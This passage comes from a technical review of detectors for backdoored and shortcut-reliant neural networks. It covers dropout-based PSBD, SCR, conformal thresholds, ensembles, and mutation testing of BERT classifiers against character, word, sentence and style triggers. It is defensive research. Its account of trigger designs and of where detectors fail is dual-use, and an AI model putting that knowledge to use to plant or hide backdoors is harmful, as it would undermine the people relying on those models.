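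Triggers may be much rarer in a deployed model's inputs. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a detector with the rates in the table's first row would flag all 100 triggered inputs in a million, along with about 104,000 clean ones. Roughly one flag in 1,000 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Verifying such a low rate would take far more than 10,000 clean inputs, since 10,000 would produce only one false flag on average.

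In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about detecting computer intrusions, as Erbacher (2022) recalls in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. According to Erbacher, most machine-learning detectors still had false positive rates of around one in a hundred.

Low precision can be acceptable when a defender is cleaning a training set. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) argues that missing a poisoned image can do far more harm than flagging a few extra clean ones. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) adds that an imperfect detector can still be useful alongside other defences. A person could also check the flagged images, but checking the roughly 9,600 in the Adaptive-Blend case would take 80 hours at 30 seconds each, and the person might miss the faint blended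 picture.

### Clean images that look poisoned

PSBD flags images whose predictions change little under dropout, but predictions for easy clean images are often stable too. The model may stay confident about a typical photograph of a ship, far from the decision boundary, but lose confidence about an unusual one, which is then not flagged. In that case, removing the flagged images would take out many of the clearest examples of a class and leave the harder ones.

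Other stability tests have the same weakness. *RPP* tested SCALE-UP, which brightens the image, on a version of MNIST in which one digit had 100 times as many images as each of the others. SCALE-UP found all the poisoned images but also flagged 84.3% of the clean ones. *RPP* attributes this to the network being so biased towards the common digit that its predictions on clean images were consistent too.

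On CIFAR-10, PSBD's false positives may be mainly clean airplanes, the class that the network's predictions shift toward under heavy dropout. Yang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this. Each class makes up 1% of the images, and PSBD flagged 1.00% of the clean images under both BadNets and ISSBA, while catching every poisoned image.

These figures suggest that in some tests PSBD identified the target class but did not separate its poisoned images from its clean ones. Such a failure would barely lower the AUROC. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so failing to distinguish poisoned images from the clean images of one class would reduce the AUROC by only 0.0025, and PSBD's AUROC for BadNets on that dataset was 0.993. Other results fit this explanation less well, such as the 8.1% of clean images that PSBD flagged under WaNet on CIFAR-100. Neither team reports false positives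 by class, so the explanation remains untested.

If the suspicion is right, deleting every flagged image would remove nearly all the airplanes, and a network trained on the rest could hardly learn the class. Li and colleagues did not retrain any network with the flagged images removed, so the effect is unknown.

Yang and colleagues retrained networks after removing the images flagged by SCR, their own detector. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack success rate to 0.54%, whereas removing the same number of images at random from each class left it at 93.6%. Overall accuracy was 94.6%, compared with 94.9% when only the poisoned images were removed, and accuracy on the target class was 93.0%, compared with 95.3%. SCR's false positive rate of 2% amounts to about 970 images, which would be a fifth of the clean images in the target class if they all came from it. Part of the difference in target-class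 accuracy may be chance, since a network trained on the original unpoisoned data reached only 92.8% on that class.

### Thresholds with an error guarantee

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a known error rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. RPP uses it with a score similar to PSU and treats low scores as suspicious. To compute the score, RPP adds random noise to the image's pixels three times, records the largest change in any class probability each time, and averages the three changes.

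With n = 100 clean calibration images and a target error rate of α = 0.05, RPP's threshold is the sixth-lowest clean score. A new clean image from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of being among the lowest six is 6/101, or 5.9%. This is just under the paper's general bound of α + 1/(n + 1), which is 6.0% here.

This is an average over possible calibration sets. For one fixed set of 100 images, the false positive rate follows a Beta(6, 95) distribution and exceeds 10% in about one set out of 20. *RPP* checked the bound 300 times on held-out CIFAR-10 images and reports 95th percentiles between 4.0% and 5.5% for n = 100. The paper's formula gives a 95th percentile near 10%, so the reported figures look more like averages. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) derives a stronger bound that holds for all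 thresholds at once, with a chosen level of confidence.

In the detection experiments on balanced CIFAR-10, RPP's false positive rate was above 6% for seven of ten attacks and reached 19.6%. The bound assumes that the inspected clean images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The network had trained on the inspected images, which may have made its predictions on them unusually stable.

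RPP also comes with a certificate, a condition that is supposed to guarantee detection. The trigger must be larger than a minimum size, which depends on the noise level and on how reliably the trigger works. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot check this condition. The proof also has a gap, because it shows that a triggered image with a low score must have a large enough trigger, while the theorem states the converse, that a large enough trigger guarantees a low score. A large trigger that stops working under noise would meet the condition and still get a high score. In one of the paper's tests, noise cut the success rate of a BadNets trigger from 100% to 77.4%.

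RPP's detection results do not depend on the certificate. On balanced CIFAR-10, it found between 89.0% and 98.8% of the poisoned images under the ten attacks. The paper compares RPP with 12 other detectors, but not with PSBD. The PSBD experiments also used different networks and poisoning rates, so the published figures cannot show which of the two detects better.

#### Controlling the share of wrong flags

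A defender may care more about the share of flags that are wrong than about the share of clean images flagged. Conformal scores can also control the expected share of wrong flags, called the false discovery rate. Each image gets a p-value, (1 + b)/(n + 1), where b of the n clean reference images are at least as suspicious. For an acceptable false discovery rate q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m inspected images by p-value, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iq/m, and flags the i images with the smallest p-values. All the p-values depend on the same reference images, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why the procedure can still be used.

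This would fix the main fault of the percentile threshold. With q = 10% and no poisoned images, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of flagging any image, provided the inspected and reference images come from the same distribution.

It also requires a much more discriminating score. With PSBD's 2,500 validation images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,501. The procedure could flag images with that p-value only if at least 200 of the 50,000 training images were more suspicious than every validation image. If clean airplanes score as low as poisoned images, the poisoned images would not stand out from the validation set, and the procedure would probably flag nothing. Li and colleagues did not try this alternative.

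### The trusted reference images

All these thresholds depend on clean reference images. Li and colleagues took theirs from the benchmarks' own test and validation sets, so they knew the images were clean and similar to the training data. A defender who suspects the whole data source may not have such images.

A small reference set matters less for a loose threshold than for a strict one. The share of clean images below an estimated 25th percentile has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points with 2,500 reference images and 4.3 with 100. SCR sets a stricter threshold for each class, at a nominal error rate of 1%. Its formula places the threshold 2.5 standard deviations from the mean clean score with 30 reference images per class, and 8.0 with three, which could let many poisoned images pass. Yang and colleagues tried 3 to 50 images per class and found that detection largely stopped improving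 at about 30.

A few poisoned images in the reference set can do more damage than a shortage of clean ones. According to *SAGE* (2026), *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) showed that five representative defences collapsed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. Some of these defences fine-tune the network on the reference set, so poisoned images in it can reinforce the backdoor.

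PSBD uses its reference images only to choose a dropout rate and a threshold. If 25 of the 2,500 were poisoned and had the lowest scores, the threshold would move only from the 25th to about the 24th percentile of the clean scores. RPP's threshold is more sensitive, because six poisoned images among its 100 reference images could determine the sixth-lowest score and let many other poisoned images pass. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that contamination usually makes conformal tests too cautious, so they flag too few outliers. Contamination can instead raise the false positive rate if the contaminating examples score as less suspicious than clean ones, as under the clean-label attacks that reversed PSBD's ranking.

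Class imbalance changes the scores. *RPP* reports a threshold of about 0.5 for balanced data, but about 0.001 when the largest class had 200 times as many images as each of the others. A threshold from the balanced dataset would be useless on the imbalanced one, so RPP recalculates it for each network. On CIFAR-10, this kept the false positive rate for Adaptive-Blend at about 10%, but the true positive rate still fell from 89.0% to 41.5%, because a new threshold cannot restore a shrunken difference between clean and poisoned scores.

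### Testing a class or a model first

SCR tests whether a class looks poisoned before it flags individual images. It approximates the network's internal outputs for each image as a weighted average of the outputs for clean reference images with the same label. The difference between the actual outputs and this approximation is the residual. A trigger shifts the residuals of many images in the same direction, so SCR measures the strength of this shared shift in each class. It checks individual images only in classes where the shift is far stronger than in the others.

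On the unpoisoned versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, no class passed this first test, so SCR flagged nothing. When Yang and colleagues removed the test, the average false positive rate on the poisoned datasets rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%.

Yang and colleagues, who designed SCR, also ran PSBD in their experiments, so the two can be compared directly. SCR's average true positive rate was above 99.5% on each of the three datasets, with an average false positive rate below 2%. For Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate, SCR flagged 493 poisoned images and about 1,770 clean ones, a precision of 22%, compared with 4% for PSBD. Unlike PSBD, SCR needs labelled reference images. It also assumes a single target class.

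A class test can still give false alarms. Activation clustering divides each class's internal outputs into two groups and looks for a suspiciously small one. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) applied it to unpoisoned CIFAR-10 in five training runs that differed only in random seed. The method flagged no images in three runs, but 3.46% and 3.00% of the images in the other two.

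*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) tests the whole model without using its training data. It adds noise to one image from each class, records how often the model predicts each label, and averages the results. A backdoored model tends to predict the target class unusually often. *CBD* sets a conformal threshold for this using the results of a few clean models trained on a small clean dataset. On CIFAR-10, the test caught 98% of models that had a backdoor with a small random-pattern trigger, and wrongly flagged 6% of clean models. If one downloaded model in 100 had such a backdoor, about one in seven flagged models would be backdoored.

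## Whether variability reveals reliance on shortcuts

Backdoor detectors look for inputs that contain a trigger, but reliance on a shortcut may be easier to notice in inputs that lack the shortcut cue, because the network then has to use other features it has learned. A shortcut can make predictions under dropout unusually stable or variable, depending on the input.

### A hospital marker, present and absent

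The pneumonia classifier described earlier recognised hospitals by a marker on the X-ray. If a scan carries the marker of a hospital with many pneumonia patients, the network can confidently predict pneumonia even when the lungs are healthy, and this prediction can survive dropout just as a triggered one does. A scan from a new hospital has no familiar marker, so only the lungs are left as evidence. If the network has learned little about lungs, its prediction lies near the decision boundary and changes from pass to pass. When the marker and the lungs point to different diagnoses, the prediction varies most if they influence it about equally.

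The earlier toy model, in which units cast votes, can illustrate these cases. The lungs replace the clean image. 60 units vote for the diagnosis that fits the lungs and 50 vote against it, which gives a net of 2 votes. A strong marker adds 8 votes for pneumonia, spread over 40 units, and a weak marker adds 3 votes, spread over 15. The dropout rate is 0.5.

| X-ray | Prediction without dropout | Margin | Passes that change the label |
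|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased lungs, strong marker | pneumonia (right) | 10 | under 0.01% |
| Healthy lungs, strong marker | pneumonia (wrong) | 6 | 0.7% |
| Healthy lungs, weak marker | pneumonia (wrong) | 1 | 33% |
| Diseased lungs, no marker | pneumonia (right) | 2 | 17% |

A detector that flags high variation would flag the correct diagnosis in the last row before the wrong one in the second row. Flagging low variation instead would catch that wrong diagnosis, but it would also flag the correct one in the first row and any easy clean image.

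Experiments on images that conflict with a cue find more variation on average. In *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening*, Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell the letter s from the letter t. A cue accompanied 95% of the s images and 5% of the t images. They tried four cues: the letter's texture, a small square in a random corner, the image's resolution, and greyscale. For all four, average uncertainty was 0.09 to 0.20 higher on images that conflicted with the cue, on a scale from 0 to 1.

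Predictions tend to vary more on images that conflict with a shortcut, but the effect is too weak to identify individual images reliably. In *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation*, Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) turned 95% of the CIFAR-10 images in five classes grey, and 5% of those in the other five. Images that broke this pattern made up 5% of the data, 20% of the most uncertain tenth and less than 2% of the least uncertain tenth. The most uncertain tenth contained about 40% of all the images that broke the pattern, but four out of five images in it followed the pattern. High variation can also have many causes besides a conflict with a shortcut. When the researchers trained a face detector, the most uncertain faces often had unusual lighting, an unusual pose or something covering part of the face.

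Both experiments sampled complete sets of weights during training instead of using dropout. The learning rate repeatedly rose and fell so that the samples could come from different solutions.

### Disagreement after training on a colour cue

In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) tested the case where a cue is missing. They used deep ensembles, each made up of three small convolutional networks trained separately from different random starting weights.

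The researchers grouped the MNIST digits into three classes, 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, and trained the ensembles on 10,000 images. In one version, they coloured the whole image red, green or blue according to its class. In another, they added a single pixel of the matching colour in the top left. The cue appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They tested the ensembles on plain images of the digit 0, which did not appear in training, and repeated each experiment three times.

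They measured disagreement by mutual information, rescaled to a maximum of 1. When all three members are certain of their predictions, it is 1 if they predict three different classes, 0.58 if exactly two agree, and 0 if all three agree.

The table compares disagreement on the zeros with the ensemble's accuracy on plain images of the digits 1 to 9 after 25 epochs.

| Cue | Share of training images | Accuracy without the cue | Disagreement on the unseen digit |
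|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97% | Widely spread, seldom complete |
| Colour | 50% | 95% | Some effect |
| Colour | 95% | 67% | Near the maximum |
| Colour | 100% | 41% | Near the maximum |
| Pixel | 50% | 87% | Similar to no cue |
| Pixel | 95% | 67% | Raised, but less than for colour |
| Pixel | 100% | 68% | Raised at first, then lower |

With a strong colour cue, each member was almost certain of its prediction, but the members chose different classes. The pixel had a weaker effect. When it appeared in every training image, the members agreed again later in training. Accuracy was still only 68%, so renewed agreement did not mean they had learned to recognise the digits well.

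Disagreement was therefore a poor measure of how much the ensemble depended on the cue. When either cue was in 95% of the images, accuracy fell to 67%, but disagreement was much stronger with the colour cue than with the pixel. When the pixel was in half of the images, accuracy was ten percentage points lower than without a cue, but disagreement looked the same. The accuracies for the pixel cue are imprecise, with standard errors of 6 to 11 percentage points.

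The charts of disagreement also show only the 20% of test images with the least confident predictions. If three members were each certain of their prediction but picked among three classes at random, they would all differ on 6/27, or 22%, of images, enough to fill such a chart with maximal disagreement. However, Wimmer and colleagues report that when every training image had colour, the members disagreed completely on virtually all test images.

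Removing the colour may also have created conflicting evidence. In a standard colour image, a white digit has equal amounts of red, green and blue, so a network that had learned colours instead of shapes could have received evidence for all three classes at once.

An ensemble of five networks gave similar results for colour. Disagreement was generally lower when the test images were plain versions of the trained digits, which suggests the networks had learned something about shapes. Disagreement remained high for colour at 100%, at least among the least confident predictions.

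Wimmer and colleagues caution that disagreement among ensemble members does not prove that a network uses a shortcut, because ambiguous or contradictory data can also lead members to different answers. The researchers would expect each member to be less certain in that case, however. They also caution that members can all learn the same shortcut and agree. In their experiment, the zeros were unfamiliar to every ensemble, including those trained without a cue, but strong disagreement was common only among ensembles trained with a strong cue.

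### Dropout passes share one trained network

The ensemble result may not hold for dropout. Suppose three networks have each learned to classify by colour. The training data determine how they classify red, green and blue images, but not colourless ones. One network may assign a colourless image to 1–3 and another to 7–9, depending on their random starting weights. But dropout passes all come from one network. If that network firmly assigns colourless images to 7–9, every pass may do so, and the mutual information will then be close to zero.

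Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, applied dropout to trained image classifiers at various rates and compared the results with networks trained separately from different random starting weights. On ordinary image datasets, the dropout versions made predictions similar to the original network's, while the separately trained networks differed much more. A higher dropout rate can increase disagreement, but it also lowers accuracy. At similar accuracy, the separately trained networks still disagreed more, and the gap widened on harder datasets with stronger networks.

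*Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) likewise describes dropout passes as too correlated, so they underestimate the variance. It suggests that training with dropout makes predictions uniform because the same weights have to work in every combination. That explanation would not apply to PSBD, which adds dropout only after training. But when PSBD's heavy dropout changed predictions on CIFAR-10, it moved most of them to a single class, which is also unlike the scattered predictions of an ensemble.

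There is some direct evidence that most versions of one network can keep the same shortcut. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, have a watermark in the lower left corner, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG-16 network on this collection and sampled many versions of the network. For each version, they computed a heatmap of the pixels that supported the label "horse". They took the 5th percentile at every pixel, so a positive value meant that the pixel had supported the label in about 95% of the versions. The watermark still stood out in the resulting heatmap.

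This result suggests that the horse prediction would appear stable under a dropout score, even though it depends partly on a watermark. The evidence is limited to a few example photographs. The researchers also do not name the sampling method for this experiment, although they used dropout for VGG-16 elsewhere in the paper.

A later paper by the same group, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021), compared heatmaps from dropout passes with those from 100 separately trained networks. The images were handwritten digits on random photographic backgrounds unrelated to the label. In the 95th-percentile heatmaps, which include pixels that had high relevance in only a few passes or networks, 87% of the positive relevance lay on the digit for dropout and 77% for the ensemble. The separately trained networks may therefore have used more varied background features.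 But the dropout network also had extra layers and trained for 100 epochs instead of 20, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout.

No published experiment appears to compare dropout with ensembles as detectors of shortcut reliance. The closest is *Beyond Deep Ensembles* by Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), which measured accuracy and calibration on data that differed from the training data. One task was recognising toxic online comments, where a network can mistake the mention of a demographic group for a sign of toxicity. On the groups with the worst results, the ensemble barely differed from a single network, while dropout was less accurate and more overconfident. All the networks started from a pre-trained language model, which may have left the ensemble's members too similar to correct one another's mistakes. An ensemble may therefore also fail to reveal a shortcut.

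### Why shortcuts are harder to find than planted triggers

PSBD needs a set of clean images for comparison, but a natural shortcut usually affects that set too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that validation and test images often contain the same misleading correlations as the training images. If the marker appears equally often in the training images and the comparison set, the difference in shift ratio that PSBD uses to choose its dropout rate will be near zero at every rate. PSBD will also set its threshold using images that contain the marker.

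Examples that contradict the cue would help, but they can be very rare and are hard to find without labels that record whether each image contains the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to create such labels with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups similar heatmaps. This worked poorly when the features were complex or the contradicting examples were very scarce. Choosing a dropout rate from a handful of these examples would also be unreliable.

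If a prediction relies on a partly valid cue, its stability under dropout is not clearly a fault. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those created by how people collect data. Water birds appear on water more often than land birds do, so a prediction that uses the water will often be right. A photographer's signature, by contrast, might appear only on the water birds in one dataset.

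Where a network stores a shortcut also varies. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied three image datasets and four architectures. The shortcuts were a watermark on CIFAR-10 images, the background in bird photographs, and the link between gender and hair colour in celebrity photographs. The researchers divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on biased data and the others on clean data.

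This let them measure how much the biased blocks had forgotten, by training the remaining blocks on clean data and comparing the remaining error with that of a fully clean network. It also let them measure how strongly certain blocks encoded the cue, by replacing those blocks with versions trained on clean data, training the rest on biased data, and measuring how far the error fell.

Early layers mainly encoded the cue, while later layers mainly lost the features that would have worked without it, though no single block accounted for all of either effect. In networks pre-trained on other images, the dataset and architecture explained 87% of the variation in where the cue was encoded. A dropout position that works for one network may therefore fail for another.

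The results concern whole blocks, so they do not show whether a cue is encoded redundantly across many units or concentrated in a few. They do suggest a limit on what dropout can reveal, because removing the units that carry a shortcut cannot restore features that the network has lost. A backdoored network keeps the ordinary features because it still has to classify clean images correctly, but a network trained on images that nearly all contain a shortcut may have few other features to use.

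*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proved that this can happen in a simple two-layer network. The correct label depended on whether two binary inputs differed, while a third input matched the label in most training examples. The network learned this simpler cue first, which then suppressed learning of the real rule. When contradicting examples became vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grew, accuracy approached 100% on examples that followed the cue and 0% on those that contradicted it. The network consistently misclassified the contradicting examples and had not learned an alternative well enough for dropout to expose it.

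In preliminary experiments, the network seemed to eventually learn the real rule as well when examples that contradicted the cue made up a constant share of the data. Separate groups of units then carried the cue and the rule. Dropout might work better on such a network, because each pass would weaken the two groups by different amounts and could change which one determined the prediction. LaBonte and Muthukumar did not test this.

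Where dropout is applied may also matter. Stone and colleagues found no clear difference in uncertainty at the end of the convolutional layers between images that followed the cue and images that contradicted it. In the network trained with the corner square, they found little correlation between how strongly a convolutional filter responded to the square and the filter's uncertainty (−0.07 to 0.17, depending on the layer). They concluded that the difference in uncertainty arose in the classification layers, where the network weighs the features it has extracted. Dropout in those layers might therefore be more informative about a conflict, although their experiment used a different sampling method and only one architecture.

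### What dropout can add to removing or swapping the cue

A defender who suspects a particular cue can test it directly by editing the image. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* recounts that Lapuschkin and colleagues found their classifier failed on the horse photographs once the watermark was gone. The defender can also swap the cue, for example by putting the marker of a high-pneumonia hospital on a healthy patient's X-ray. If this changes the diagnosis to pneumonia, the marker influenced the answer. In the toy model, a strong marker does change the diagnosis, and the new diagnosis holds in 99.3% of dropout passes, so a dropout score alone would make this wrong answer look dependable.

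Dropout can be more useful when removing the cue leaves the label unchanged, because a test that checks only the label would not detect the loss of support. In the toy X-ray with diseased lungs and a strong marker, the network still predicts pneumonia after the marker is removed, but its margin falls from 10 to 2 and the label-change rate rises from almost zero to 17%.

A defender who can add dropout to the network can usually read the margin too, which shows the loss without any extra passes. Dropout also shows how much the remaining evidence conflicts. For example, a margin of 2 changes sign in about 17% of passes if 60 units support it and 50 oppose it, but never if 10 units support it and none oppose it, even though the ordinary prediction is the same in both cases.

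The comparison is more precise if the defender uses the same dropout masks for the original and edited images, because part of the random variation then cancels out. Erasing a marker can leave an unnatural patch, and the unfamiliar patch alone may make the network less stable. As a control, the defender can erase a patch of the same size elsewhere in the scan and check whether dropout variation rises by as much. Replacing the marker with one from a hospital where pneumonia is rare avoids leaving a blank patch, but it adds evidence against pneumonia as well as removing evidence for it.

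Dropout may also help choose which images to edit. In Stone and colleagues' 2022 experiment, images that contradicted the colour cue were four times as common as usual among the most uncertain tenth. Someone looking for a common pattern would be more likely to notice the cue in that tenth than in a random sample. Images with very stable predictions are also worth checking, because a strong cue can go unnoticed there. Heatmaps like those of Bykov and colleagues can point to a feature that nearly every pass uses in these images, such as the watermark, and editing the image can then show whether the prediction depends on it.

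## Text, object detection and other forms of model noise

Dropout is one of several ways to disturb a network and see which predictions survive. Another comes from software engineering, where mutation testing makes small random changes to a program and checks whether its tests catch them. For a neural network, a mutant is a copy with randomly altered weights or units. After Jin and colleagues had tried model mutation on images, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *BDMMT*, applied it to text and compared five kinds of change:

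- Gaussian noise alters selected weights by random amounts.
- Weight shuffling rearranges the incoming weights of a unit.
- Blocking sets a unit's outgoing weights to zero.
- Inversion flips the sign of a unit's output before the activation function.
- Switching swaps two units in the same layer, so each one's output goes where the other's should.

Blocking is the closest to dropout. A mutant with 5% of its units blocked behaves like a single dropout pass with the same units off, apart from the rescaling. But the mutant is permanent, so the defender runs every input through the same set of mutants instead of drawing new masks.

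The earlier toy model, in which unit j contributes a vote $v_j$, shows how strong these disturbances are. The table assumes that each disturbance affects a random fraction m of the units.

| Disturbance | Average margin | Variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout with rescaling | $\sum_j v_j$ | $\frac{m}{1-m}\sum_j v_j^2$ |
| Blocking | $(1-m)\sum_j v_j$ | $m(1-m)\sum_j v_j^2$ |
| Inversion | $(1-2m)\sum_j v_j$ | $4m(1-m)\sum_j v_j^2$ |

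At m = 5%, inversion causes four times as much variance as blocking and about as much as dropout at a rate of 16%. It also lowers the average margin by 10%.

The toy model leaves out that inversion can switch units on, while dropout can only switch them off. Many activation functions turn negative values into zero or nearly zero, so inversion switches active units off and inactive ones on. Under dropout, an output of zero stays zero. This difference could matter for backdoors, since Wu and Wang suggested that backdoor units are dormant on clean images. Inversion might switch on such units for a clean input and push its prediction towards the target class, making clean predictions less stable.

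### Planting a known backdoor to find an unknown one

Wei and colleagues studied BERT, a 12-layer language model that users can adapt to classify texts. Their defender has downloaded a BERT classifier that may contain a backdoor. The defender has clean texts but no triggered ones, and so plants a second backdoor to get some:

1. Choose three triggers, one each at the level of characters, words and sentences. Retrain a separate copy of the classifier on texts poisoned with each trigger.
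2. Make 100 mutants of each retrained copy.
3. Run clean texts and texts with the planted trigger through the copy and its mutants. For each text, record the absolute change in the predicted probability in every mutant, which gives a list of 100 numbers.
4. Train a small neural network, the detector, to tell the lists for triggered texts from those for clean texts.
5. Process each new input with all three copies and their mutants, and flag it if the detector classifies any of its three lists as triggered.

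The detector learns from the planted backdoor whether low or high variation is suspicious, so the defender does not have to decide this in advance. In a first test with inverted units, predictions changed much more on 100 clean film reviews than on 100 triggered ones, but the detector could have learned the opposite pattern just as well.

The defense works only if the attacker's backdoor responds to mutation much as the defender's planted one does. The experiments made this likely by using similar triggers for both, but a real attacker might choose a less similar one. At the character level, the attacker replaced five characters near the start of a text with lookalikes from other alphabets, and the defender replaced three in the middle. At the word level, the attacker inserted a sentence containing "movie", "dinner" and "computer", while the defender's sentence contained "friends", "cinema"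 and "weekend". At the sentence level, both used text from the same kind of language model, with different length and search settings.

The method also needs many clean texts. For the film reviews, the defender had 32,500, made up of 30% of the original training set and the whole validation set. Wei and colleagues assume that the defender knows the target class. If the defender doesn't, they would repeat the procedure for each class. Every new input requires 303 passes, one through each of the three retrained copies and their 300 mutants.

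### How much the operator matters

Wei and colleagues first compared the five mutation operators using a planted trigger of the same type as the attacker's. The table shows the true positive rate / false positive rate after altering 5% of the weights or units. The first three columns are for IMDB film reviews. The last is for SST-2, a set of shorter film reviews, where the attacker's trigger was a rewrite in the style of the Bible.

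| Operator | Characters | Words | Sentences | Bible style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 99.9% / 0.3% | 26.4% / 2.2% | 89.7% / 1.2% | 80.4% / 33.1% |
| Weight shuffling | 99.1% / 0.3% | 71.1% / 1.4% | 89.9% / 3.3% | 84.6% / 11.1% |
| Blocking | 100% / 0% | 59.6% / 1.1% | 96.5% / 0.7% | 88.4% / 5.4% |
| Inversion | 99.8% / 2.9% | 96.0% / 3.7% | 84.2% / 11.2% | 96.3% / 54.0% |
| Switching | 100% / 0% | 56.6% / 2.4% | 96.3% / 2.8% | 89.8% / 5.9% |

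Every operator detected the character triggers, which BERT processes as a run of unknown symbols. On word triggers, the true positive rate for the same backdoor ranged from 26% with Gaussian noise to 96% with inversion. Inversion is the harshest unit-level change in the toy model, but harshness alone does not explain its success, because it did worst on sentence triggers.

Wei and colleagues did not test dropout, but their results for blocking give the best hint of how it might perform. Those results were erratic on word triggers. Blocking found 35.1% of the triggered reviews when 3% of units were blocked, 59.6% at 5% and 34.7% at 7%. The paper gives one result per setting, so the random choice of mutants or the training of the detector may explain the peak at 5% as much as the mutation rate does. BERT's developers trained it with 10% dropout, so it should tolerate weak dropout fairly well,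 and a detector would probably need a higher rate.

Inversion seems to have failed on the Bible-style trigger by flagging reviews assigned to the target class, whether or not they contained the trigger. Its results were identical at mutation rates of 3% and 5%, and the false positive rate was 54%. SST-2 has only two classes. If the mutants were so damaged that they put every review in the target class, the predicted probability would change little for reviews that the intact model also put there. The detector would then flag nearly all triggered reviews and about half of the clean ones, which matches the results. Wei and colleagues do not break the false positives down by class, but PSBD's results on airplanes raised the same suspicion.

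Wei and colleagues chose inversion for word triggers, switching for character triggers and blocking for sentence triggers after seeing how well each operator detected the attacker's reviews. A real defender could not make that comparison, but the same choices also worked on two other datasets. With all three planted backdoors in use, BDMMT detected 100% of character triggers, 89.4% to 93.4% of word triggers and 96.6% to 100% of sentence triggers across IMDB, Yelp reviews and AG News articles. False positive rates were between 1.8% and 9.7%, except for character triggers on AG News, at 17.7%. Wei and colleagues suggest that lookalike characters affect these short articles more.

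A text version of STRIP detected character triggers well in two of the three datasets but found at most 14.3% of sentence triggers. The paper's AUC values match the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate at a single threshold, so they should not be compared with AUROCs.

#### Triggers made of style

With a style trigger, the attacker rewrites the whole text in a certain style rather than adding fixed characters or words, and the classifier learns to associate that style with the target class. For this test, the defender planted one backdoor triggered by poetic style, used blocking at a rate of 3%, and tried to detect four other styles.

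| Attacker's style | SST-2 | Hate-speech | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 92.1% / 5.4% | 78.8% / 3.7% | 92.9% / 1.9% |
| Lyrics | 69.6% / 6.3% | 48.4% / 5.7% | 94.4% / 1.6% |
| Shakespeare | 82.6% / 5.5% | 53.3% / 3.9% | 76.3% / 1.6% |
| Tweets | 84.8% / 4.6% | 21.1% / 4.7% | 89.9% / 1.7% |

The results varied widely with style and dataset. Wei and colleagues attribute the low detection rates on the Hate-speech dataset to meaningless texts in it, but that does not explain why the method found 79% of the Bible-style texts and only 21% of the tweet-style ones in the same dataset. A planted poetic trigger may resemble some styles more than others. The three rival detectors did much worse, with none finding more than 38% of the triggered texts in any of the twelve tests.

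### Noise large enough to drown the input

A defender can also use noise to test the model without examining any particular input. *ProP* (Ren and Li, 2024) adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 10,000 to the unit outputs in every layer of an image classifier. It then feeds in arbitrary images or random pixels and counts how often the model predicts each class. The noise is so strong that the predictions no longer depend on the input. A backdoored model predicts the target class nearly every time, while a model without a backdoor spreads its predictions over several classes.

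Clean images drifted similarly towards the target class under PSBD's heavy dropout. Here the drift itself is the signal, so the test checks whether predictions concentrate in one class rather than whether an input's prediction is unusually stable.

Ren and Li summarise the counts in a benign score,

$$\beta_s = (1-p_{\max})\,\frac{s_{\text{rest}}}{s_{\text{all}}},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the share of predictions in the most common class, $s_{\text{all}}$ is the standard deviation of the shares of all classes, and $s_{\text{rest}}$ is the standard deviation without the most common class. A low score suggests a backdoor. With four classes and shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.6 × 0.082/0.112, or 0.44. With shares of 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, it is below 0.001.

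The second factor can make the score misleading. If the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, then $s_{\text{rest}}$ is zero, so the score is also zero and suggests a backdoor, even though 60% of the predictions fall outside the most common class. Using the share $p_{\max}$ alone would avoid this error.

In the experiments, average scores still separated backdoored models from clean ones well. Clean models averaged 0.31 on CIFAR-100, 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on GTSRB. Under five attacks, backdoored models averaged at most 0.099, and most averaged below 0.025. Ren and Li report that a threshold on the score identified every backdoored model, but they set that threshold empirically.

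Ren and Li conclude that the score is reliable only for networks with enough capacity. On GTSRB, backdoored networks with six, seven, eight and nine convolutional layers scored 0.253, 0.066, 0.015 and 0.003. They do not give scores for clean networks of the same sizes, so it is unclear whether a threshold could still detect the six-layer network. They also tested only convolutional image classifiers. Clean networks can drift too, as one did towards cats under PSBD, so a low score alone does not prove that a model has a backdoor.

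### Object detection and reinforcement learning

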